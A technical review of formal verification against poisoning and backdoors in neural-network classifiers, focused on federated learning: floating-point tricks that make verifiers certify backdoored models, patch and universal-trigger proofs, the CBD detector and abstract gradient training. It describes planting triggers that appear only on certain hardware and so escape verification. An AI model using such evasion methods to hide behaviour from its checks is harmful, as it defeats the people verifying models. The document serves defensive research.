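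A neuron in a real network adds up hundreds or thousands of products, and the programmer rarely chooses the order. According to *TAO* (2025), which proposes a way to check neural-network computations run by someone else, deployed systems produce different results because they split sums differently, merge neighbouring operations, and schedule work differently from one run to the next. Some fast convolution methods, such as Winograd's, also rearrange the calculation itself to save multiplications.

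### Errors in the verifier and differences in deployment

Rounding can introduce errors into the verifier's calculations, which can make the proof wrong. Even if those calculations are correct, the proof can fail because rounding makes the deployed network differ from the one the verifier analyzed.

*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the first problem. The researchers planted a backdoor in an MNIST classifier that changed the prediction whenever the top-left pixel was brighter than 0.05. They then checked the classifier with MIPVerify, a complete verifier that passes the problem to an optimisation program. At a perturbation bound of 0.1, MIPVerify reported that an attacker could cause errors on 4.38% of test images, the same figure as for the clean network. The true figure was 100%. The optimisation program had lost a small number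 when adding it to a very large one, as in the sum above, so it missed the backdoor.

A verifier can avoid this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) points out that DeepZ and DeepPoly were designed to do so. However, the allowance these two verifiers make for rounding error assumes that the deployed network computes each neuron as a plain sum of products. Zizzo and colleagues do not say whether their implementation includes such an allowance.

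Jia and Rinard's main experiment shows how much the deployed software matters. They ran two honestly trained networks, with their weights unchanged, using five convolution routines from PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. They dimmed each test image until MIPVerify could only just prove it safe, then looked for a permitted change that altered the prediction. They found one in 82 of 320 cases, including 32 of the 64 cases that used the Winograd routine but only 8 that used one of the other graphics-chip routines.

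These images were chosen to leave almost no margin. An incomplete verifier has some protection here because its loose bounds leave room for rounding. CROWN, which works much like DeepPoly, proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images safe but none of the dimmed ones, so it issued no false proofs. This protection failed when Jia and Rinard chose the architecture and weights themselves. CROWN certified their network as robust, but they found adversarial examples for it under all five routines.

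In *No Soundness in the Real World* (ICML 2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity extended this to the verifiers that had looked safest. They planted behaviours that appear only in particular computing environments, and every verifier configuration they tested, including DeepZ, missed at least two of them. With the same weights, one network was 98.11% accurate in one environment and 0.11% accurate in another. The verifiers had analysed the full-precision network, in which the behaviour never appears. Careful rounding inside the verifier does not help, because the verifier wrongly assumes that the deployed network behaves like the full-precision one.

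Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, isolates this second problem by testing a certifier that does all its calculations in exact fractions, so any false certificate must come from rounding in the deployed network. For three honestly trained 32-bit image classifiers, Murray searched around every certified test image at the usual perturbation bounds and found no false certificates. False certificates did exist at much smaller bounds, between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, where the attacker starts from an image almost exactly on the boundary between two classes.

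The result changed when Murray altered the weights so that the networks passed very large numbers between layers. These numbers cancel in exact arithmetic, but in floating point their rounding errors remain. Near one million, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 0.0625 apart. The altered MNIST model still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, against 98.40% before, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images. Murray found that 24 of these certificates were false. The same change produced 204 false certificates on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10, where they made up 7.9% of the certified images. These are minimum counts, since the search can miss adversarial examples.

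Rounding is therefore a minor issue when the weights come from honest training and a serious one when an attacker chooses them.

### Why federated learning is exposed

None of these experiments involved federated learning, so its vulnerability can only be inferred, but the conditions are closely matched. Jia and Rinard give the example of someone who uses a verifier to decide whether to accept an untrusted network, which is what the federated server does each round. When malicious clients control the median, they supply all the weights. The finished model then runs on clients' own devices, which may use different chips, software and number formats. Few of them are likely to match the server exactly.

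Such an attack would also avoid the difficulty that stopped the adaptive attacker of 2021, who had to make a weak model pass proofs on hundreds of images. A model whose weakness appears only on certain phones could be robust in exact arithmetic, and its certificates would then be valid for exact arithmetic. It could pass the ordinary and PGD tests on the server's machine for the same reason. Drawing fresh secret images would not help either, because sampling estimates how often the proof succeeds, not whether the proof applies to a given phone.

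A fixed architecture would rule out some of these attacks, because a federated client can't add neurons or layers. Zombori and colleagues added both to the network they attacked, and spread their unusually large weights over 20 or 50 extra layers to disguise them. The MNIST model of Zizzo and colleagues has only four layers with weights, though its two convolutional layers have the same size and number of filters as those in the network Zombori and colleagues attacked. Murray's alteration is harder to exclude because it adds no neurons, but it needs bias terms, the constants added to each neuron's sum. Murray's original models lacked them, but most networks have them. A server could guard against at least this version of the attack by omitting bias terms or refusing very large ones.

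Averaging would probably limit the attack too, because the attack relies on weights that cancel almost perfectly, and they are unlikely to do so after the server averages them with honest clients' weights. An attacker who saw every honest update in advance might correct for this, but that is a strong assumption. The median doesn't provide this protection when most clients are malicious, and Krum doesn't provide it when it selects a malicious update.

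A server that uses the median could add noise to the weights itself. Zombori and colleagues added a little random noise to every weight before verification. This permanently disabled their backdoor in about half of cases. In the rest, the backdoor still worked, but the verifier could detect it. They suggest approving the noisy model instead of the original, so that the approval remains valid if the noise has disabled the backdoor.

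Their networks used 64-bit numbers, for which noise of one part in a billion was enough, but a 32-bit weight would round that noise away. With noise of one part in a million, accuracy stayed at 98.11%, and in a case where the backdoor survived, the verifier exposed it on 91.03% of test images. They tested the noise only against their own attack and expect that other attacks are possible.

The server could also have clients test the combined model on their own devices, as in the voting scheme of Andreina and colleagues. A fall from 98.11% to 0.11% would be obvious to any client whose device triggered it. But this test would not reveal a behaviour that needed both a certain device and a secret trigger in the image.

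### Making the deployed arithmetic match the proof

One repair is to give up floating point. In fixed-point arithmetic every number is a multiple of some small unit, so sums are exact and their order doesn't matter, provided that no sum becomes too large to store. Jia and Rinard describe a version that can run on ordinary floating-point hardware. If every activation is a multiple of s₀ and every weight a multiple of s₁, each exact product is a multiple of s₀ · s₁, and so is any sum of such products. The device can therefore round its result to the nearest such multiple. This removes the error completely as long as

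s₀ · s₁ > 2E

where E is the largest error any of the devices could make. If both units are 1/256, for example, the products are multiples of 1/65,536, and rounding removes any error smaller than about 0.0000076. The server would have to convert the combined model to this format before certifying it, and clients would have to run it in the same format. In 2020 Jia and Rinard considered robust training and verification much less developed for such networks than for ordinary ones.

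Another repair keeps floating point but makes every device perform the same operations in the same order, and has the verifier model that exact sequence. Libraries that give reproducible results exist, but *TAO* notes that they run more slowly and take engineering work. The verifier also needs a full description of the calculation, and *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that common network exchange formats, such as ONNX, leave out the necessary details. The few studies that attempt this kind of proof write the network as a program, usually in C, and verify that. For a federated system with many kinds of phone, the server would need either one program that runs identically on all of them or a separate proof for each.

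### Leaving room for rounding

Murray's own repair allows the devices to differ and proves that the differences are too small to matter. It doesn't use zonotopes. It relies on a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the margin between two logits can change for each unit of change in the input. In exact arithmetic, an image is safe if its margin m is larger than L · ε, where ε is the perturbation bound. Murray subtracts two further amounts:

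m − L · ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0

Here m is the margin the device computes. E₁ is an upper limit on the rounding error for the original image, and E₂ is an upper limit for every image within the bound. If m = 2, L = 5 and ε = 0.3, then m − Lε = 0.5. With E₁ and E₂ at 0.01 each, 0.48 remains and the proof succeeds. If an attacker's weights raise both to 0.3, the result is −0.1 and the proof fails.

The error limits hold for any order of addition, so they cover the most common difference between devices. Murray's certifier rejected every false certificate from the earlier tests, and it certified nothing on the three altered models at the usual bounds. The next table shows the share of test images it certified on honest 32-bit models. For the last column, it also ran each model in 64-bit arithmetic and used the measurements to tighten the error limits.

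| Task | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| Handwritten characters, 47 classes | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |
| Particle-physics data, 2 classes | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The large loss on CIFAR-10 comes mainly from the task. A network with the same architecture lost only 1.16 points on a 62-class set of handwritten characters. CIFAR-10 images have many more input values and a smaller perturbation bound, so the rounding allowance is large compared with the change the proof has to cover. In 16-bit arithmetic, which some devices use to save memory and time, the certifier proved nothing on any model.

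Murray assumes that rounding is standard and that the activation functions add no rounding of their own, which is true of ReLU but not tanh. The certifier checks that no number grows too large for its format. Murray used a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a mathematical argument, to verify the theory but not the Python code that applies it.

The method would not yet work on the 2021 federated system. It handles only fully connected layers, but Zizzo and colleagues' networks are mainly convolutional. Winograd's routine would also violate its assumption that each neuron is computed as a sum of products. Murray used networks trained to have small Lipschitz constants, so clients would have to train differently.

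The perturbation bounds also differ. Murray limits the Euclidean length of the change to an MNIST image to 0.3. If all 784 pixels may change, this guarantees safety only up to a change of about 0.011 per pixel. The federated server's check covers changes of up to 0.1 to every pixel, which would require a Euclidean bound of 2.8.

Abstract interpretation can make a similar allowance by widening each enclosure to include rounding. GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics chips, does this, but in Murray's comparison its 32-bit mode proved almost nothing on four of five image models. For networks running in 64-bit arithmetic, it lost no certificates when it included rounding. Murray's models had eight to twelve hidden layers and were trained for a different kind of proof, so the loss might be smaller on the shallower networks of Zizzo and colleagues. A server could also have clients run the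 finished model in 64-bit arithmetic, but this would be slow on many phones, and the proof would still depend on every device following the arithmetic the verifier assumed.

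## Can verification rule out a hidden trigger?

The federated check certifies small changes to every pixel, but many backdoors rely on a large change to a few pixels, such as a white square in one corner. On MNIST, a 3-by-3 square covers nine of the 784 pixels and can change each by up to 1, the full range from black to white, so a proof at a bound of 0.1 does not cover the resulting image. A bound of 1 would cover it, but would also cover every other possible image, including clear pictures of the other nine digits, so no useful classifier could pass the check.

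A verifier can cover the square by starting from a different set of images, in which the nine pixels take any value and the other 775 stay fixed. Abstract interpretation handles this set the same way as the earlier one. But proving one image safe from every patch does not show whether the model has a backdoor, because a backdoor involves many images that share one trigger.

### One trigger for many images

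An adversarial attack can change each image differently, but a fixed trigger has to work on most images. A model can therefore have an adversarial example for every image and still have no fixed-trigger backdoor.

Suppose the attacker may add the same amount d, between −1 and 1, to one pixel of two images. The margin by which the correct class leads is

image A: 0.5 + d  and  image B: 0.5 − d

The attacker can change the prediction for A with d = −0.8 and for B with d = 0.8. Each margin can fall to −0.5, so a verifier that treats the images separately can't verify either one. But the two margins always add up to 1, so they can't both be negative, which means no single value of d changes both predictions. A relational verifier can prove this because it analyses several runs of the network together and tracks what they share.

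### Freeing the pixels under a patch

In *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, Pham and Sun (2022) used abstract interpretation to prove that a network has no backdoor of a given size. Their trigger is a rectangular patch that replaces the pixels beneath it and has the same contents and position on every image. The user chooses the patch size, the target class and the success rate to rule out.

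The core of the method checks whether any patch could send all K images in a set to the target class. For each position on the image, the verifier does the following:

1. It takes the first image, lets the pixels under the patch have any value from 0 to 1, and fixes the rest.
2. It bounds the logits with DeepPoly. If the target's highest possible logit is below another class's lowest, no patch at this position works on that image. One such image rules out the position, so the verifier moves to the next position.
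3. Otherwise, it keeps DeepPoly's linear constraints, adds the condition that the target has the highest logit, and goes on to the next image.
4. It joins the constraints from all K images, using the same variables for the patch in each. If no values satisfy them all, it rules out the position.
5. If a solver finds such values, the verifier tries them on the real network, because DeepPoly's bounds may have been too loose. If they fail, a numerical search looks for a patch that does work.

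The verifier returns "safe" if it rules out every position, "unsafe" if it finds a working patch, and "unknown" otherwise. A 3-by-3 patch has 26 × 26, or 676, possible positions on an MNIST image.

### From a few images to a success rate

Real backdoors rarely work on every image, so Pham and Sun repeat this check on many random sets. A trigger that works on a share θ of images works on all K images in a random set with probability θᴷ, which is about 59% for θ = 0.9 and K = 5. If such a trigger existed, a sound verifier could prove at most about 41% of random sets safe. Proving clearly more than 41% safe is therefore evidence against any trigger that works on at least 90% of images.

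The method uses a sequential test to decide when the evidence is strong enough, updating a likelihood ratio after each set. With the paper's settings, the test compares a 39.95% chance of proving a set safe with a 41.95% chance. Each set proved safe multiplies the ratio by 0.3995/0.4195, or 0.952, and each failure to prove a set safe multiplies it by 0.6005/0.5805, or 1.034. The test rules out the trigger when the ratio falls to about 0.0101.

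If every set is safe, this takes 95 sets, the number Pham and Sun report for target digit 0 on a small network. Target digit 2 took 188 sets. By the same formula, 55 of those must have failed and 133 (71%) must have been proved safe, still well above 41%.

The next table gives the fewest sets needed with the same error settings, and the average running time per target digit on two ReLU networks.

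| Success rate to rule out | Images per set | Chance such a trigger defeats a set | Fewest sets needed | Time, 3 layers of 10 neurons | Time, 5 layers of 50 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 59% | 95 | 32 minutes | 5.7 hours |
| 90% | 10 | 35% | 150 | 47 minutes | 8.2 hours |
| 80% | 5 | 33% | 155 | 56 minutes | 9.2 hours |
| 80% | 10 | 11% | 206 | 69 minutes | 10 hours (time limit) |

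A larger set of images makes each proof easier, because the trigger has to work on more images at once. But the trigger is then less likely to work on every image in a given set, so the test needs more sets to rule it out.

Pham and Sun ran the full test on six small networks. In the setting with a 90% success rate and five images, they ruled out a trigger for all ten target digits on three networks and for nine digits on a fourth. One network with tanh units reached the ten-hour limit in every setting.

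### What the patch proofs covered

In a broader experiment, Pham and Sun checked 51 networks trained with clean data, using a single set of images, the first 100 in the MNIST test set. Ten target digits per network made 510 tasks, and they proved 455 of them safe, including every task on the six larger networks, three of which were convolutional. The average time per target ranged from 14 seconds to nearly six hours on the small networks, and from about six minutes to four hours on the larger ones.

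These 455 proofs establish less than the sequential test because they rule out only a patch that works on every image checked. About 90 images would typically remain after the researchers removed misclassified ones and those already in the target class. A patch with a 99% success rate would fail on at least one of 90 random images about 60% of the time, so the proof could succeed on a model with a nearly perfect backdoor.

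They also poisoned 45 networks by stamping a white 3-by-3 square on 20% of the training images. Their search recovered the exact square from 33 networks, in 50 seconds on average. The attack had failed on the other 12, either because the square worked on fewer than 80% of images or because the network put every image in the target class.

Recovering every successful trigger is a good result, but the researchers made the search easier by first keeping only images on which the planted square worked. A server could not select images this way because it doesn't have the trigger.

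### Solving for the trigger directly

*VPN* (Sun, Usman and colleagues, 2022) passes the search for a trigger to existing verifiers such as Marabou, which can solve for pixel values exactly. Given one image, a patch position and a target class, the verifier finds patch values that produce the target. VPN then tries the same patch on the other images. If the patch fails on more than k of them, VPN excludes that exact combination of values and runs the verifier again.

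VPN declares a model free of poisoning once it has found k + 1 images on which no patch works, since any patch would then fail on more than k images. This is valid if the solver has proved each of those images immune. But the published algorithm also counts an image if the search for a shared patch times out, so a "poisoning free" result reached after a timeout is not a proof. Timeouts are likely because excluding one combination from a continuous range leaves infinitely many others.

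The proof also doesn't use the fact that the images share a trigger. In the earlier example, VPN could never count image A or image B as immune, because each can be attacked separately, even though no single value of d works on both.

Sun and colleagues mainly tested VPN as a search tool. On two small poisoned MNIST networks, it found patches that worked on about 95% to 97% of images. The same patches worked on 40% to 81% of images in larger networks trained with the same poisoned data. They therefore suggest that a defender could train a small substitute for a large model and check the substitute instead.

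A federated server cannot easily train a substitute model because it doesn't have the clients' training data. Even if it did, a malicious client can plant a backdoor by changing the weights directly, and a substitute trained on the data would not contain that backdoor.

Speed is also a problem. On a road-sign network, one solver run took about 85 minutes to produce a patch that made the network classify just over 30% of images as "turn right".

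Networks trained without poisoning can also have such triggers. On two clean MNIST networks, a patch found by VPN caused 57.3% and 68.2% of images to be classified as the digit 2. Pham and Sun found patches for two target digits in a clean network, each with a success rate of at least 80%. A server that finds a working trigger therefore still has to determine whether someone planted it.

### Faint triggers across the whole image

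The stripes that Zizzo and colleagues used change many pixels slightly, so a small patch does not describe them. Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, certify a model against any one faint pattern added to every image. For each image and each wrong class, they compute a linear lower bound on the margin:

margin ≥ a · δ + b

Here δ is the shared pattern, and a and b are fixed numbers from the analysis. An optimisation program searches for the δ within the perturbation bound that leaves the fewest images certified. In the two-image example, it would find that at least one image stays certified whichever allowed δ the attacker chooses, so certified accuracy is 50%, compared with 0% from separate proofs. The program needs yes-or-no variables for each image and class but none for individual neurons, so the number of these variables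 doesn't grow with the network.

This raised certified accuracy from 54.3% to 67.0% on an adversarially trained MNIST network at a bound of 32/255. Zeng and colleagues also derive a limit on how far a random sample's result can exceed the accuracy on the whole population. For a normally trained network at 6/255, a sample of 1,000 images guaranteed 84.73% accuracy against any shared pattern, with at least 90% confidence.

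They then certified poisoned models. When the trigger changed each pixel by at most 5/255, certified accuracy dropped sharply compared with a clean model's, and the drop began before the bound reached 5/255. This resembles the federated result on CIFAR-10, where certification at 1/255 flagged a model with a trigger of 6/255. When the trigger was a visible square, the clean and poisoned models had the same certified accuracy, so the test could not distinguish them.

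In *Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit*, Suresh, Banerjee and Singh (2024) tightened these proofs by splitting ReLUs into separate cases while tracking the shared pattern. On one CIFAR-10 network at 5/255, their verifier certified 59.8% accuracy, compared with 55.0% for the best verifier that treated each image separately and 50.4% for the method of Zeng and colleagues. So on this network, splitting ReLUs helped more than tracking the shared pattern did in Zeng and colleagues' method, and combining the two worked best.

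The improvement takes considerable computation. Suresh and colleagues allowed one minute per image, or 50 minutes for a set of 50, and they say deterministic verifiers do not scale to networks trained on very large datasets such as ImageNet. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) proposes splitting on the difference between two runs instead of on single neurons. It applies this to global robustness, not backdoors, and describes case-splitting as still "much underexplored" in relational verification.

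### A detector with a guarantee

The detector in *CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) needs no declared patch. It looks for the effect of a small trigger that still works when random noise is added to the image. If noise rarely disables the trigger, a large region around each triggered image must belong to the target class. If the trigger is also small, the original image lies close to that region, so adding noise to clean images will often push them into the target class.

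The detector takes one correctly classified image from each class and classifies 1,024 noisy copies of it. It records the share of predictions that each class receives, averages these shares over the images, and uses the largest average as the score. With ten classes, the score is near 0.1 if noise rarely changes a prediction, and higher if many of the noisy images are classified as the same class. The defender compares the score with those of clean "shadow" models, which it trains on a small dataset of its own, and raises an alarm if the score is unusually high.

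An alarm is guaranteed if

Δ < σ · [ Φ⁻¹(1 − s) − Φ⁻¹(1 − π) ]

Δ is the Euclidean length of the largest change the trigger makes to any of the chosen images, and σ is the noise level. The alarm threshold s comes from the shadow models. π is the share of noisy triggered images that the model still assigns to the target class, measured on the image where the trigger is weakest. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

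With σ = 1, s = 0.3 and π = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.52 + 1.28, or about 1.8. A white 3-by-3 square on a black greyscale background has a length of 3, so it falls outside the guarantee, although the detector may still catch it.

In the experiments, for random triggers with a length of at most 0.75, the guarantee covered up to 98% of attacks on both CIFAR-10 and a road-sign dataset, but only 40% on the harder TinyImageNet. For visible squares, it covered 25% of attacks on CIFAR-10 and 15% on road signs. The detector caught more of the squares than the guarantee covered, 75% on CIFAR-10 and 90% on road signs. In the same setting, it also raised an alarm on 25% of clean CIFAR-10 models but on none of the clean road-sign models.

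This guarantee ensures that verification detects certain strong, small triggers, but a model that passes may still contain a larger or more fragile one.

### Triggers that escape

The patch proofs depend on a correct guess about the trigger's shape. A user who is unsure can declare a larger square that would cover the real trigger. The proof is still valid, but more pixels can vary, so the bounds get looser and the check is more likely to end in "unknown". Pham and Sun suggest adaptations for some other attacks. If a trigger affects only one class, such as pictures of a particular person, the verifier can check only images of that class. If the attacker blends a pattern into the image at a known strength, the verifier can add that blending to its constraints.

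Triggers that depend on the image are much harder to cover. Pham and Sun give the example of an artificial reflection, which the verifier could model only if the reflection's location were known. CBD also misses WaNet, an attack whose subtle changes differ from image to image. Xiang and colleagues largely disabled WaNet by adding noise to each input and taking a majority vote over the predictions, with little loss of ordinary accuracy. This protects the model in use but does not help the server decide whether to accept an update.

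*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, reports that formal verification also misses triggers made of several parts and triggers hidden in an image's frequencies. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a backdoor that lets a malicious trainer generate adversarial examples at will. Ruling out every 3-by-3 patch as a trigger would not rule out such a backdoor.

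Better software may not remove all of these limits. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) studies how hard it is to decide whether some patch, with pixel values from a finite list, sends every input in a region to the target class. This problem is one level harder than certifying robustness in the polynomial hierarchy, a standard ranking of computational problems. Unless the hierarchy collapses, which most theorists doubt, no method that makes only a polynomial number of robustness checks can always give the right answer.

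This is a worst-case result about every input in a region. Pham and Sun avoid the extra difficulty by checking small sets of images, since testing a proposed patch on five images takes only five runs of the network. Their conclusion about the whole population is therefore statistical.

Deterministic proofs have been hard to scale even without this extra difficulty. *Cert-SSB* (2025) describes how certified backdoor defences have adopted randomised smoothing as a more practical alternative. Smoothing takes the most common prediction across many randomly noised copies of an input, so its guarantee holds for the smoothed model, not the original network.

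### Could a server check for triggers every round?

The full patch proof is too slow for that. Pham and Sun's convolutional MNIST networks resemble the one in the 2021 federated experiments, and one set of 100 images took 111 to 195 minutes per target digit, with ten digits running in parallel. The sequential test needs at least 95 sets of five images. If each set took as long as a set of 100, the test would take seven to 13 days. If each took a twentieth of that time, the test would still take about nine hours at minimum, and training may have 2,000 rounds.

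A server could instead run the proof once, before it releases the finished model. This timing suits the attack of Zizzo and colleagues, in which malicious clients wait until training is nearly over, because a backdoor planted then is likely to be in the final model. The server would need to keep earlier versions in case the check found a trigger.

For faint triggers, a relational proof could replace the separate proofs that the federated server already runs. At one minute per image, as in the experiments of Suresh and colleagues, certifying 1,000 images would take about 17 hours, and 100 images about 1.7 hours. The simpler method of Zeng and colleagues avoids case-splitting, so it would probably suit a server better, but its bounds are looser.

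CBD is fast enough to run every round. With ten classes it needs 10,240 predictions per model, and the server can train the shadow models in advance. Ten shadow models worked about as well as 100 in most of the tests. But they would need the same adversarial training as the clients' model, because that training changes how a network responds to noise. Xiang and colleagues did not test adversarially trained models.

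False alarms may be a bigger obstacle than speed. At the usual 5% significance level, CBD could stop about 100 of 2,000 honest rounds. The detection rates for visible squares came from a more aggressive setting, which discards the highest fifth of the shadow models' scores. With many shadow models, the theoretical limit on false alarms in that setting is 24%, or 480 rounds. These alarms would probably come in long runs, because a federated model changes little from one round to the next. If an honest model scores just above the threshold, its successors may too, and training could stall.

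Comparing each new model with a trusted earlier one would reduce this problem. The server could raise an alarm only when the CBD score, or the success rate of the best patch it can find, is clearly higher than the earlier model's. This would also account for triggers that honest training produces by itself.

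## Can the damage from poisoning be bounded before any update arrives?

A server could work out in advance every model that a limited amount of poisoning could produce. If all of those models classify an image correctly, no attack within the limit can cause an error on that image, even if the server never identifies the poisoned update. Inspecting a finished model catches only the problems that the inspection covers, and the server has to repeat it as training continues.

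*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) bounds the damage from poisoning in ordinary training, where one party holds all the data. It encloses the weights in a set that grows as training proceeds, whereas the proofs in earlier sections kept the weights fixed and enclosed a set of images.

### Enclosing a training run

The simplest version gives each weight an interval. At the start every interval has zero width, because the trainer knows the initial weights. Each training step then has three parts:

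1. For every example in the current batch, the trainer bounds the gradient, allowing the weights to lie anywhere in the enclosure.
2. It combines these bounds into the lowest and highest average gradient that an attacker could cause by tampering with up to n examples.
3. It moves the enclosure. The new lowest value of a weight is the old lowest value minus the step size times the highest average gradient. The new highest value is the old highest value minus the step size times the lowest average gradient.

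In the first part, both factors in a product may now be uncertain. If a weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and its input between −1 and 2, the trainer multiplies each end of one interval by each end of the other. This gives −0.9, 1.8, −1.1 and 2.2, so the product lies between −1.1 and 2.2. The trainer bounds the outputs this way, then works backwards through the network to bound the gradients.

The second part depends on what the attacker may do. An attacker who may only change pixels slightly has a limited effect on each gradient, but one who may replace a whole example could cause a gradient of any size. For this case, training has to clip every entry of each example's gradient to between −κ and κ. With b examples in the batch, the bound is

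highest average gradient = (sum of the b − n largest upper bounds + nκ) / b

and the lowest follows in the same way. The trainer applies this rule to each weight separately, as if the attacker could choose different examples to replace for different weights. No real attacker can do that, so the enclosure is larger than it needs to be.

After the last step, the trainer runs the network on a test image, using the whole enclosure of weights. If the predicted class's lowest logit is at least as high as every other class's highest logit, no permitted poisoning could have changed the prediction. The guarantee assumes that a poisoned run uses the same initial weights, data order and training settings as the clean one.

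### Ten clients and one weight

Suppose ten clients fit a single weight w, whose correct value is 0.5. Nine are honest, and each sends the gradient w − 0.5. The tenth is malicious and may send any value from −1 to 1. The server starts at w = 0, averages the ten gradients and uses a step size of 0.1.

In the first round, the nine honest gradients are all −0.5 and add up to −4.5. Adding the malicious gradient puts the sum between −5.5 and −3.5, so the average lies between −0.55 and −0.35. After the step, w lies between 0.035 and 0.055. These bounds are exact, since the malicious client can reach either end.

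In the second round, each honest gradient lies between −0.465 and −0.445, depending on where w ended up. The average gradient then lies between −0.5185 and −0.3005, and the interval rule gives

lowest w = 0.035 + 0.1 × 0.3005 = 0.06505
highest w = 0.055 + 0.1 × 0.5185 = 0.10685

The true range is narrower. Writing m for the malicious gradient, one round changes w to

w − 0.1 × [0.9(w − 0.5) + 0.1m] = 0.91w + 0.045 − 0.01m

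With w = 0.035 and m = 1 this gives 0.06685, and with w = 0.055 and m = −1 it gives 0.10505.

As in the earlier two-input example, intervals lose a connection, here by combining the highest w with the gradient that belongs to the lowest w. In reality, the honest clients pull w back by 9% of any deviation each round, but the interval rule adds 9% to the width instead. The two widths therefore develop very differently:

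true width: new = 0.91 × old + 0.02
interval width: new = 1.09 × old + 0.02

| Rounds | True range of w | Interval bounds | Interval width relative to true width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.035 to 0.055 | 0.035 to 0.055 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.067 to 0.105 | 0.065 to 0.107 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.146 to 0.230 | 0.128 to 0.248 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 0.237 to 0.373 | 0.153 to 0.457 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 0.330 to 0.518 | −0.087 to 0.936 | 5.4 |

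The true width never exceeds 0.222, however long training lasts. After 20 rounds the intervals can't even show that w is positive.

A zonotope would be exact here, because it tracks how the weight w depends on each malicious gradient. After two rounds, w = 0.08595 − 0.0091m₁ − 0.01m₂, where m₁ and m₂ are the two malicious gradients, which gives the true range of w. A real network is harder to bound, because its gradients multiply uncertain weights by uncertain activations, and a zonotope has to approximate such products.

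### Intervals against exact bounds

Sosnin and colleagues measured how much precision is lost by using intervals. They trained a ten-parameter classifier on 128 two-dimensional points and let an attacker flip one label. They compared intervals with mixed-integer programming, which describes the training run exactly with equations and yes-or-no variables, then searches for the lowest and highest value of each parameter. They could also solve a linear approximation or split the run into shorter stretches. The width in the table is summed over all ten parameters.

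| Method | Total width | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 339.7 | 2.2 seconds |
| Linear approximation, all 14 batches together | 207.7 | 157 seconds |
| Mixed-integer, one batch at a time | 198.5 | 290 seconds |
| Mixed-integer, five batches at a time | 52.2 | 15 hours |
| Mixed-integer, all 14 batches together | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

The intervals are 22 times as wide as the best bounds, which took almost 1,500 times as long to compute. There were so few points that the researchers could try every possible label flip, and they found that each of the best bounds was tight, meaning that some flip moved the parameter exactly that far. But the time needed to solve such programs can grow exponentially with their size, and this one had only ten parameters.

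For larger models, *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) uses intervals, tightened where possible with linear bounds similar to DeepPoly's. One experiment fine-tuned the last layer of a model that separates normal from abnormal retinal scans. Each batch had 6,000 scans, half of them from a disease class that an attacker might have poisoned. The certified accuracy, which is the accuracy guaranteed despite the attack, stayed at or above the model's accuracy before fine-tuning until the attacker could mislabel about 600 scans per batch, or change about 500 of them by more than 0.02 per pixel.

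Backdoors were harder to bound because the proof has to cover changes to both the test image and the training data. Even without poisoning, a change of 0.009 per pixel at test time brought certified accuracy below 50%.

On MNIST, they certified only against flipped labels and first reduced each image to 32 numbers. They compared their interval bounds with Deep Partition Aggregation, which splits the training data among 3,000 models and takes a vote. The interval bounds took a few seconds to compute, whereas training the 3,000 models takes about 20 hours, but voting gave the stronger guarantee in every setting they tried.

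The MNIST model trained for only three steps, each on all 60,000 images. Sosnin and colleagues say that useful bounds often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual, and that intervals are particularly loose for classifiers with many classes. They say the extra running time is typically less than that of training itself, but their measurements range from 1.3 times the ordinary time per step for a self-driving model to nearly ten times for the retinal scans.

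Federated learning has the opposite conditions, with small quorums and many rounds. In the one-weight example, reducing the quorum from ten to five would widen the interval after 20 rounds from 1.02 to 1.83. Without tighter bounds, the analysis could not come close to covering the 2,000 rounds assumed in earlier sections.

### The server does not have the data

A more basic obstacle is that the calculation needs every honest training example. In the one-weight example, the server had the formula for an honest client's gradient, w − 0.5, so it could compute what that client would have sent from any other starting point. A real server receives only the update computed from the model it sent out, so it can't compute how an honest client would have responded if earlier poisoning had produced different weights.

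No published work appears to have adapted Abstract Gradient Training to federated learning. The closest work may be *Certified Uncertainty Propagation in One-Shot Federated Bayesian Models via Posterior Event Transport* (2026), which uses interval bounds to verify whole regions of weights in a federated Bayesian model, which keeps a probability distribution over its weights. Regions that are safe for individual clients may not be safe after the server combines them, so the method verifies each combined region again.

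Clients could in principle do the missing calculation themselves. The server would send them the lowest and highest value of each weight, and each client would return an interval for its update, clipped to ±κ. False intervals from up to n malicious clients could make the enclosure larger but not unsound. This is because the server adds up the b − n largest upper bounds it receives, where b is now the number of clients in the quorum, and that sum is at least as large as the sum for any b − n honest clients.

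This scheme would have several drawbacks. Interval arithmetic takes up to four times as much computation as ordinary arithmetic, each client would send two extra numbers per weight, and the intervals would reveal more about the client's data. Clients also usually take many gradient steps before they send an update, and each step would loosen the bounds.

It would also fail against the attacker that Zizzo and colleagues describe. In their set-up, all five clients in the quorum are malicious in about ten of 2,000 rounds. The server doesn't know which rounds these are, so a guarantee would have to set n to five in every round. The honest clients' intervals would then drop out of the formula, and the enclosure would contain everything that clipping allows.

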